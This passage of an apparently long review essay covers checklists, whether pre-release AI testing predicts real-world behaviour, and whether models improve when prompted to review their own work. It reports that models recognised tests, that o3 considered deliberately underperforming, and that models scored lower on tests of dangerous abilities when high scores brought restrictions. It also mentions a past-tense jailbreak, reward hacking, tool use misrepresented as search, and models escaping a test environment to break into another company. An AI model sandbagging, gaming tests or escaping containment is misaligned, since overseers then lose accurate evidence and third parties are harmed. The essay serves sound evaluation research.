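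Attendants at the coached facilities measured blood pressure more often, which should identify women at risk of seizures, who can then receive magnesium sulfate. But they did not give the drug more often. In the 3,274 observed births, from both groups of facilities, attendants gave it to seven women. Semrau and colleagues mention gaps in technical skills, the management of complications and the quality of supplies, most of which they did not measure.

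Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods (2013), in *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, observed operations and interviewed staff at two British hospitals and one African hospital, which they call Mbile. Staff at Mbile lacked equipment they needed to carry out the checklist. The hospital had no surgical marker pens, but nurses always ticked the box to confirm that someone had marked the site of the operation. It also had too few pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, and surgeons rarely cancelled an operation for lack of one. Anaesthetists there already knew the value of the device, so a reminder to use it would have taught them nothing.

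All eight of Haynes's hospitals, in contrast, already had pulse oximeters and antibiotics but used them inconsistently, which a reminder can fix. This would explain why the surgical checklist worked there and the childbirth checklist failed in Uttar Pradesh, but the studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

Checklists may also need longer to work than a trial lasts. This may be true of CHECKLIST-ICU, whose randomised phase lasted less than eight months, as the Brazilian researchers themselves suggest, but it fits the other studies poorly. Haynes and colleagues began collecting data in the first week of checklist use and still found a large improvement. In India, practice worsened over time. Attendants used the checklist at admission in 57% of observed births while coaches were visiting often, but in only 17% once the coaches had gone. The use of oxytocin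 soon after delivery, which reduces bleeding, fell from 80% to 54%.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The blood pressure problem has a close equivalent in AI. A checklist can get a team to measure how often a model gives dangerous answers, but measuring protects nobody if the team doesn't know how to train the model to stop giving them. A team should therefore count as having acted on a finding only if its fix works.

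The decline after coaching would probably happen among AI developers too, since they also forget and lose interest. But AI companies can automate many of their checks, which hospitals can't do with hand washing, and automated checks don't depend on coaching.

Other differences suggest that the medical results may overstate how well AI checklists work. Medical checklists mostly contain practices that earlier studies had shown to work, and two large trials still found no benefit to patients. Few items on AI checklists have comparable evidence.

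Harm is also easier to count in medicine than in AI. Researchers in Uttar Pradesh could telephone a mother within weeks and learn whether her baby had survived. A person an AI system wrongly rejects for a job may never find out, and a company may not hear about a harmful conversation. A trial of AI checklists could report no effect because nobody noticed most of the harm.

Failures also spread differently: a surgical team that forgets the antibiotics puts one patient at risk, while a serious defect in an AI model may affect every user. A checklist that stops one bad release in several years could therefore be worthwhile, but an average over a few launches would be unlikely to show that benefit. Unlike a surgeon, who cannot undo an operation, an AI company can also withdraw a model from everyone at once, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update.

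Before-and-after comparisons are more likely to mislead in AI than in surgery. Haynes and colleagues could argue that surgery was unlikely to change much in less than a year, but an AI company may replace its main model two or three times in that period.

Even without a trial, an AI company could learn which checklist items change what its teams do, and which they would have done anyway, by recording its checks the way Bodí and colleagues did. When the doctor asked about a safety measure, the answer showed whether the team had already taken it, took it because of the check, or could not take it, or whether it did not apply. Over the year, the check changed a patient's care on 6.7% of the occasions when a measure applied. The figure was 31% for ventilator alarms and 0.3% for the position of the bed rails.

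## Whether passing pre-release checks predicts safer AI systems

Developers who test a model before release have to assume that it will behave much the same for users as it did in the tests. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They call this an "evaluation gap". They also think that reliable testing became harder during 2025, because models more often recognised tests and found loopholes in them. The report covers evidence published before December 2025. Since then, OpenAI has compared its predictions with what its models did after release, and the results are better than the report would suggest, though only for fairly common kinds of misbehaviour.

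### Why a pass may not carry over to use

Test designers often choose difficult inputs because ordinary requests rarely cause trouble, so a model that fails 5% of a test may fail far less often in use. It may also fail in ways the test doesn't cover. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. The same model could have passed a test made up only of present-tense requests.

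Users also adapt. Someone who meets a refusal can reword the request or split it into harmless-looking steps, and then tell other people what worked. Honest users also give a more capable model tasks they would not have given its predecessor, so records of how people used the old model become a poorer guide to how they will use the new one.

A model's tools and permissions affect how much harm a mistake can do. If a chatbot suggests a command that deletes the wrong files, nothing happens until a user runs it, but an agent with permission to run commands may delete the files itself. A test without internet access is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave with an email account and a company's passwords.

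Developers may also change a system after testing it, by rewriting its instructions, adding tools or training it further. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models that researchers trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks were similar to those of more reliable models, so a company that repeated only those benchmarks after the change would have missed the problem.

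### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make it behave differently in tests than in use. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike the software in the Volkswagen scandal, which engineers designed to detect them.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study with OpenAI that included clear examples of a model reasoning that it might be in a test. One of the tests, "Lazy Checklist", gives a model unrealistic tasks to see whether it will falsely mark them as complete. In excerpts that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that the tasks made no sense and might be a clue that this was a test. In another test, a model answers questions after learning that a high score may lead its developers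 to remove some of its knowledge. There, o3 wrote that it might be in a test and considered doing badly on purpose. These excerpts show that models sometimes reason this way, but not how often.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. It compares real ChatGPT conversations with several sets of tests. One set, from the 2025 study, looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Another looks for reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a good score without doing the task. Another, SWE-bench, is a public set of programming problems.

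| What the researchers measured | Real conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| The model's reasoning states that this is a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| The model's reasoning discusses how someone oversees or grades it | 0.12% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

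The first row measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, and it nearly always can. The copy seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It also recognised about 99% of the transcripts from two private tests that OpenAI uses in its system cards. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works.

The second row counts recognition only when the model put it into writing. The third is broader and includes cases in which the model reasoned about its grader without necessarily doubting that the task was real. None of the three rows shows the share of tests in which awareness changed the model's behaviour. But Williams and colleagues found that such reasoning appeared to affect the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in their simulations of ordinary use.

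How test recognition is measured can greatly change what a developer concludes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 27% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be about 8%, which is close to the true rate. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate will be 2%, and the developer will underestimate the true rate by a factor of five. The table's figures for GPT-5.2 in the scheming tests support either assumption.

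A model's awareness of how its results will be used can also distort tests of ability. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. A developer who relied on those scores could release the model with too few safeguards.

### Predictions from replayed conversations

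If models recognise artificial tests, one remedy is to test them on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes such a method. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, removes identifying information, cuts each conversation off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing prohibited sexual content or lying about the use of tools. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to predict how often the new model will misbehave after release, then checks the prediction by making the same measurement on the released model's real conversations.

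The replayed conversations largely avoid the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed rate. If a kind of misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a prediction that accurate would be between about 7 and 15.

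A prediction is useful only if it improves on what the company could have guessed without it. Williams and colleagues compared their predictions for GPT-5.4 with two alternatives. The simpler one assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model. The other used OpenAI's existing tests, which contain difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Those tests cover only nine of the 20 categories.

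| Categories in which replay gave the better prediction | All | Rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | Rate changed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with assuming no change | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |
| Compared with the difficult prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

Overall, replay was not clearly better than assuming that nothing would change. It did better in the categories where behaviour did change, which matter most in a launch decision. But a company learns which categories those are only after release, so it can't know in advance which predictions to trust.

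Williams and colleagues registered their first predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before they looked at the results. The April predictions are a fair test of the method because nobody could have adjusted them to fit the outcome, but they came too late to inform the launch. The March predictions beat the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories and the difficult prompts in 7 of 9, but neither advantage was statistically significant.

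The worst error was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 but observed 35.2. When they applied the method to an earlier release, GPT-5.1, they found that it would have revealed this behaviour before any user encountered it. Replay can therefore reveal a new kind of fault and still badly underestimate how common it will be.

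To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any systematic difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation, for example from tools that worked differently. These flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

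OpenAI considers this good news because a company can improve its simulation more easily than it can foresee what users will ask. That may be too optimistic for a model with new abilities, since the four releases were all chat models of the same family and people probably used them in similar ways. Rates of misbehaviour also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. This was partly because OpenAI kept updating the models' instructions, so a prediction that is right in the first week may be wrong a month later.

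A close match between prediction and observation doesn't prove either number is right, because the same model graded both sets of replies. If it missed half of all deceptive replies both before and after release, the prediction would look perfect even though the true rate was twice as high.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten such failures daily. To find such rare harms, developers still need tests that deliberately provoke the model, which have all the problems of artificial inputs.

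Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of these conversations to predict which of two models would misbehave more, and they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their predicted rates of misbehavior were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. An independent auditor could therefore roughly check a company's claims, at least for chat.

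### Harm during testing

Agents are harder to test realistically because their work depends on tools. A single coding session can involve hundreds of actions that read or change files, websites and other systems. If a developer connects an unreleased model to the real systems, the test itself could cause the leaks or damage it is meant to predict.

Testing an AI system can harm other companies before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The agent that contacted a public chatbot in September was still in training. Counting incidents only from each model's release date would leave out both events, so a company that wants to know whether testing makes its systems safer also has to count the harm that happens before release.

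Simulated tools are one way to reduce this danger. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with a coding agent. A second model imitated the tools' responses, using the original session, a copy of the code and examples of real responses. A third model then saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model worked without those materials, the figure was 11.6%.

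The simulation kept the agent's actions away from live systems, but it may also hide the most dangerous behaviour, because a second model can only estimate how a real system would respond to an action nobody has tried before. To test whether an agent can break out of its environment, a developer may still need a real environment, with stronger protection around it than OpenAI had in July.

### From a demonstration to a harder test

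Many companies that buy AI tools use a much simpler check than OpenAI's tests. They watch the tool complete a task and approve it if the answer is right. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) examined how much buyers can learn from such a demonstration, using six tasks from financial services, such as extracting a fund's terms from a document and checking whether a closing balance matched a list of transactions. Four models did each task with three different sets of instructions, for 72 combinations.

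A combination passed the demonstration if it got everything right once, on one document. The stricter "production bar" required at least 99% accuracy across all documents and three repeated runs, the same answer in each run, and quotations that appeared in the source. If a tool gave a confidence level, that level also had to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the demonstration, and 32 of those also passed the stricter test. A buyer who knew nothing about a tool would therefore give it a 44% chance of passing the stricter test, and a successful demonstration would raise that to 56%. A failed demonstration was more informative, because none of the 15 combinations that failed it passed the stricter test.

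Inaccurate answers contributed to 22 of the 25 failures among tools that had passed the demonstration. The other three failed only because they gave different answers to identical inputs, which a single run can't reveal. One model did about as well as chance at telling whether a balance matched, and it gave the correct size of the discrepancy much less often. It would have passed about half the time in a demonstration that asked only whether the balance matched.

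The stricter test was also flawed, because one answer key was wrong. Two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. The data had passed all the automatic checks, and Ahuja found the error by investigating a result that seemed implausible.

Despite its name, the production bar is a harder test that Ahuja devised, not a measure of what happens in production. None of the tools went into use as part of the study, and most of the tasks used artificial documents that were cleaner than real ones. The results show how poorly an easy test can predict a harder one, but the study did not measure how well the harder test predicts errors at work.

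### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are a rare case in which checks before sale can be linked to problems afterwards. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared with the agency's recall records up to November 2024. Most of the devices had reached the market by a route that does not require manufacturers to run a new study in patients. Because all 950 had passed the FDA's check, the researchers compared them by the evidence behind their clearance.

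Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which led to 109 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate that earlier research found for all devices that used the same route.

Lee and colleagues checked the FDA's summary of each device for any clinical validation reported by the manufacturer, either on existing patient data or in a new trial. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). If manufacturers recalled 4% of the devices with reported validation, for example, they would recall about 10% of the others. The estimate adjusts for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020.

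The type of manufacturer had a stronger association with recalls than validation did. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But publicly traded companies may sell more units of each device, so more doctors could notice a fault, and they may have larger departments for reporting problems. The researchers did not adjust for the number of units in use.

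Differences in use could distort the result for validation as well. If the devices without validation were more widely used, they could have more recalls without being any worse. Age could also distort the result, because older devices have had more time to accumulate recalls and the adjustment only separated devices into two periods.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A manufacturer has to discover a fault before it can recall a device, so a bad product that nobody monitors may have no recalls. The study left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so a company could have fixed a serious fault without appearing in the data. The FDA's summaries may also omit validation that some manufacturers carried out.

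Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require new trials before clearance, or let clearance expire unless the manufacturer supplies evidence. Their data give little reason to prefer new trials to cheaper studies of existing data. Recalled devices averaged 2.0 recalls each if they had been validated in a new trial, 1.9 if validated on existing data, and 3.4 if no validation was reported.

### Predicting outcomes and improving them

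A test can predict harm perfectly without preventing any. Suppose a company develops 100 models, 20 of which have a serious defect, and has a test that identifies every defect. If the company releases all 100 regardless of the results, the 20 that failed will cause incidents and the 80 that passed will not.

The second company repairs the 20 defective models before release. All 100 now pass, and none causes an incident. A researcher studying the released models would find no relationship between test results and harm, because every model passed, even though testing had kept the defects from reaching users. The more reliably a company acts on a test, the less researchers can learn from its released models about whether the test works.

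The association between validation and fewer recalls could have several explanations. Validation may have exposed faults that manufacturers then repaired, or kept the worst devices off the market. In either case, requiring validation should make devices safer. But careful manufacturers may both validate their devices and build them better. If that is the main explanation, a requirement would improve safety much less, because a careless manufacturer could run the cheapest study that satisfied the rule and sell the same device.

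A test can also become less accurate when developers train a model until it passes, because the model may learn to do well on the test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues mention an experiment in which human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. They also warn that penalising a model for evading oversight can teach it to evade the monitoring instead. Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training. Replay has an advantage because developers can test each release on fresh conversations, although a model could still learn to satisfy the grader.

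There is much less evidence that testing improves outcomes than that it predicts them. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well AI companies' risk management works in practice, partly because few incidents are on record. OpenAI reports that it has used replay to guide repairs and launch decisions, but gives no example of how often a model misbehaved before and after a repair. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions using the new model and found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The comparison gave OpenAI a warning, but it doesn't measure the effect of any repair.

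## Whether models improve when prompted to check their own work

The effect of a self-review prompt is easier to measure than the effects of most other checks, because researchers with an answer key can score the work before and after the review. In many experiments, the score fell after the review.

### Draft, critique and revision

In the usual procedure, the model writes a draft, the user prompts it to review the draft, and the model writes a critique and then a revision. Some versions leave out the written critique. The prompt can be very short. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), Zhang began one with "Let's quickly double-check the reasoning above" and then told the model to keep its answer unless the question contradicted it. Researchers call the procedure intrinsic self-correction if the model receives no new information, such as a search result or the output of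 a test.

A review can do harm because a model may talk itself out of a right answer. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, b the share of those right answers that the review spoils, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then:

accuracy afterwards = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and then checks its work. If it changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 15% of its wrong answers, it loses 40 right answers and gains 30, so accuracy falls from 80% to 79%. Accuracy falls even though the model is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

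The review improves accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than ab. Dividing both sides by b(1 − a) gives the break-even condition:

c/b = a/(1 − a)

If a model gets half its answers right, checking its own work breaks even when it spoils right answers at the same rate as it corrects wrong ones. At 80% accuracy, the correction rate has to be four times the spoiling rate, and at 95% it has to be 19 times. A review that spoils 5% of right answers lowers accuracy once the model is above about 95.2%, even if it corrects every mistake. A prompt that helps one model could therefore hurt a more accurate one.

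The formula treats all answers as equally important. Zhang also considers the case where spoiling an answer matters λ times as much as repairing one, which changes the condition to c/b = λa/(1 − a). Suppose the review looks for dangerous advice, and making a good answer uselessly cautious does half as much harm as leaving a dangerous one unchanged. Then λ = 0.5, and the review in the example is worthwhile because its ratio is 3 and the required ratio is only 2.

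### Self-correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. According to Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Kamoi and colleagues argued in a 2024 survey that researchers often overstated the benefits of self-correction because their set-ups were impractical or their comparisons unfair.

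Some of the early improvements depended on the answer key, which someone who needs the model's answers would not have. If researchers use the key to ask the model to revise only its wrong answers, b is zero and accuracy can't fall. In the example, it would rise to 83%.

Newer models can correct themselves on some tasks. Stav and colleagues tested five models, mostly from 2025 and 2026, and got the best results on logic puzzles in which the model must set variables to true or false to make a formula true. Solutions to these puzzles can be very hard to find but are easy to check. After one review, Mistral Large's score rose from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Each model changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the puzzles.

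Results on other tasks were much less consistent. The first four rows of this table come from Zhang and the last three from Stav and colleagues. The rates and ratios are calculated from their published counts and percentages.

| Model and task | Right at first (a) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Wrong answers repaired (c) | c/b | c/b needed to break even | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
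| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, school mathematics | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27.3% | 10.7 | 12.3 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert exam questions | 11.0% | 77.3% | 12.4% | 0.16 | 0.12 | +2.5 |
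| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam questions | 34.2% | 27.3% | 16.0% | 0.59 | 0.52 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard reasoning (multiple choice) | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25.0% | 7.2 | 5.3 | +1.1 |

Both Llama models corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell because it started with so many more right answers. A model that started at 80% accuracy and changed answers at the smaller Llama's rates would fall to 72%.

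Some of the smaller Llama's large gain may come from finishing answers or putting them in the required form, rather than from finding mistakes in its reasoning. Its first score of 17% is surprisingly low for school mathematics, and Zhang counts a missing answer as wrong.

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than three quarters of its right answers on the expert exam, and its score still rose, though the gain could be due to chance. It had so few right answers to begin with that it could change most of its answers without losing many points. Such a gain doesn't show that the model can tell which of its answers are wrong.

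DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and the two Gemini models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves during that stage, leaving fewer errors for a separate review to fix. The Gemini models' gains of about a point fit this explanation, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill gained much more. Phi's small loss is hard to interpret because about half of its first attempts hit the length limit before the reasoning was complete.

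Zhang tested 29 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) in 82 combinations of model and task. Review lowered accuracy in 39 of those combinations, including 20 of the 28 on reading questions. The results are rough, since Zhang could check only two of the 82 combinations against records of individual answers. None of the models was a leading commercial one.

Stav and colleagues also asked other language models to rate how easy it is to verify answers to each type of reasoning problem. Models tended to improve more on the types rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), which supports the idea that a model needs something definite to check. But the researchers compared a single attempt with an attempt plus a review, which uses more computation. They did not test whether the models would have improved as much by solving each problem several times and choosing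 the most common answer.

The wording of the prompt matters too. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to reading questions with five different review instructions, some urging the model to keep its answer and others to switch. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with the neutral wording. The instructions that pushed hardest for a switch added more harmful changes than useful ones.

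A company could also ask a model to review its answer only when a review is likely to help. Zhang trained small classifiers to make this choice from the first answer and signs of the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on reading questions, reviewing everything lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while selective review raised it to 86%. The method failed for Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, where reviewing everything raised accuracy from 56% to 84% but selective review left it at 56%. These figures are exploratory because Zhang could not confirm in every case that the classifier was trained and tested on separate questions.

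### Security reminders for coding models

Many users judge a model's code by whether it works, but working code can still let an attacker in. A security reminder may therefore draw the model's attention to a risk the task did not mention. The reminder comes before the draft, so that the model takes care while writing, whereas a self-review prompt comes afterwards.

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had 11 models write the server side of web applications, such as a calculator that takes a sum from the user and returns the result. The easiest way to build it is to run whatever the user types as code, which lets an attacker run anything. The researchers tested whether each application worked and then attacked it. The best model produced working applications in about 60% of the 392 tasks, and attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working applications from each model.

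The researchers then tried two reminders on some of the stronger models. A general reminder to follow good security practice considerably helped the three reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but not the others. The second reminder named each vulnerability the application might have and explained how to avoid it. It produced the largest share of applications that both worked and resisted the attacks, but generally reduced the number that worked at all. Vero and colleagues call this reminder unrealistic because a developer would rarely know all the vulnerabilities in advance.

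The trade-off looks smaller with recent models. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. The agent's instructions describe only what the code should do. Hidden tests check whether the code works and whether it contains the original vulnerability. The researchers ran four models twice, the second time adding one sentence that asked for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

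| Model | Working code, without → with the reminder | Working and secure code | Share of working code that was vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 72% → 47% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 75% → 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 76% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 76% → 73% |

With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 97 more solutions that were both secure and working, but 7 fewer that worked, secure or not. The small changes in working code could be due to chance, since each model tried each task only once. Like *BaxBench*, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) raises concern about lost functionality. It kept its reminder simple partly because optimising it for security might further reduce how often the code worked.

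Wu and colleagues built every task around a known vulnerability and favoured difficult ones, so the vulnerability rates don't apply to ordinary code. The comparison between the two runs is more informative. It resembles the experiment in which human code reviewers found far more flaws after a one-line instruction to look for them.

The reminder also helped more than switching between models. Without it, at least one of six models produced secure, working code for 198 of the 450 tasks (44%), which is the most a company could achieve by running all six and always picking the best result. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol alone reached 46%.

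Each model still failed to produce a secure solution for over half of the tasks. Wu and colleagues think this means the models don't know enough about secure coding. This seems most plausible for vulnerabilities that depend on an unstated policy, such as which personal data a web page may reveal. The reminder helped very little with these, and a human programmer who didn't know the policy might fail too. For errors in handling memory, the three models that responded to the reminder produced secure code about half the time, and other evidence suggests that lack of knowledge isn't the main obstacle.

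### Reviewing code after writing it

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took 20 real memory vulnerabilities in widely used C and C++ projects, removed the code around each one, and asked agents to write the missing part. Each project had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere was safe and one where it had the same kind of flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the vulnerability 91% of the time when the similar code was safe, but only 42% when it was flawed. A general security reminder raised these figures to 100% and 68%, so flawed code elsewhere in the project still made a large difference.

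The researchers then asked three agents about vulnerable code each had written: "Review the implementation you just wrote. Does it contain any bugs?" Claude Opus 5.5 identified the specific vulnerability in 64% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 70% and GPT-6 Astra in 76%. In their final messages on the original task, Claude Opus 5.5 had warned of the problem in 12% of cases and the other two in none. The researchers also asked the agents, in a separate copy of each conversation, why they had written the code that way. About three quarters of the answers cited similar, equally vulnerable code elsewhere in the project. The agents had enough knowledge to recognise most of the flaws but generally did not use it until asked.

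This is good evidence that a direct question helps an agent find vulnerabilities, but finding them is only part of a self-review. Sun and colleagues did not ask the agents to repair the code, so c is unknown. They also asked only about vulnerable code, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would report a nonexistent bug in secure code and break something while fixing it.

Under this formula, the same prompt could be very useful in a project full of bad examples and harmful in one with good examples. Suppose an agent finds 70% of the vulnerabilities and successfully repairs 90% of those, so c is 0.63. In the project with bad examples, where 42% of the new code is secure, the review would help unless it made more than 87% of the secure code insecure. In the project with good examples, where 91% is secure, the review would do harm if it made more than about 6% of the secure code insecure.

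The harm can accumulate over repeated reviews. If every round makes the same share b of correct answers wrong and corrects the same share c of wrong ones, accuracy moves towards c/(b + c), whatever it was at the start. With b = 0.05 and c = 0.15, that limit is 75%. A model that starts at 60% improves with each round, but one that starts at 100% falls to about 78% after ten.

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, studied code that started out secure. They took ten C and Java programs in which neither software tools nor experts had found a vulnerability, and had GPT-4o revise each one ten times in a row. They repeated this with four kinds of prompt and counted the vulnerabilities that appeared:

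| What the prompt asked for | Vulnerabilities | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Better performance | 124 | 37 |
| A general improvement | 67 | 14 |
| A security review and better security | 38 | 7 |

The security prompt led to the fewest vulnerabilities, but there were still nearly four per program over the ten rounds. GPT-4o sometimes replaced standard encryption software with its own, or added layers of protection that did not fit together. It also used methods that experts no longer consider safe.

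All the programs were secure at first, so the experiment could measure only the harm that reviews do, not their benefit. The security prompt also asked the model to improve code that did not need it. A prompt that allowed the model to answer "no changes needed" might have done less damage. Stav and colleagues saw a similar problem in a word game, where Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell.

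*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports another experiment with GPT-4o, on 96 chains of revisions. Even when prompts explicitly asked the model to strengthen security, the rate of degradation was 28.6%. Typical failures included removing code that checked the user's input. GPT-4o is now old, so neither experiment gives a good estimate of b for the agents companies use today. Still, unattended agents may revise the same code many times, and even a low b adds up.

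### Leniency towards a model's own work

A model may also judge its own work poorly because it is biased in its own favour. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models tended to rate identical work as more correct and less harmful when it was attributed to them. Letting the models reason before rating the work did not remove the bias.

The bias seems to be stronger for bad work. GPT-5 rated its own incorrect code higher than Claude Sonnet 4 did, but there was no similar inflation for correct code. This comparison is weaker than the one with identical work because the two models may have different standards. For open-ended questions, the bias was modest and inconsistent.

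In the formula, leniency should lower both b and c, because a model that rates its answers highly changes fewer of them. If it is most lenient towards bad answers, c falls further than b, so the review's benefit shrinks more than its harm.

In an extreme case from Zhang's data, OLMo-3-7B reviewed its answers to 1,319 mathematics problems and its score did not change. Only 533 of the original answers were right, but the model explicitly approved 869, so at least 336 of the approved answers were wrong. Self-favouring bias may have had little to do with this, because the instructions told the model to keep each answer unless it found a definite error, and the software kept the first answer whenever the model's decision was unclear. Such caution can protect right answers, but it can also leave wrong ones uncorrected.

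### Fresh models, tests and human reviewers

Anthropic's advice to have a fresh model try to refute the result makes sense if the problem is that models are too lenient on their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, models judged an essay more leniently when it appeared as their own work in an earlier turn of the conversation. A new conversation removes that cue. But a copy of the same model has the same gaps in its knowledge, so it may, for example, accept an outdated encryption method that the first copy chose.

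A different model may avoid vulnerabilities that the first one introduces. Wu and colleagues found that, without a reminder, Claude Fable 5 solved 113 tasks securely, the most of the six models they tested, while at least one of the six solved 198. The extra 85 tasks are an upper limit on what the other five models could add as reviewers. A reviewer would still have to detect the vulnerability in those tasks and get the first model to repair it, and no model avoided the vulnerability in the remaining 252. None of these experiments directly compared self-review with a fresh reviewer on repair and spoilage rates.

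Running tests gives the model information that it can't get by rereading its work. Tests can also be used to accept or reject revisions. In the earlier example, a perfect test would preserve all 800 right answers, because any revision that spoiled one would fail the test and be discarded. With the same 30 repairs, accuracy would rise to 83% instead of falling to 79%.

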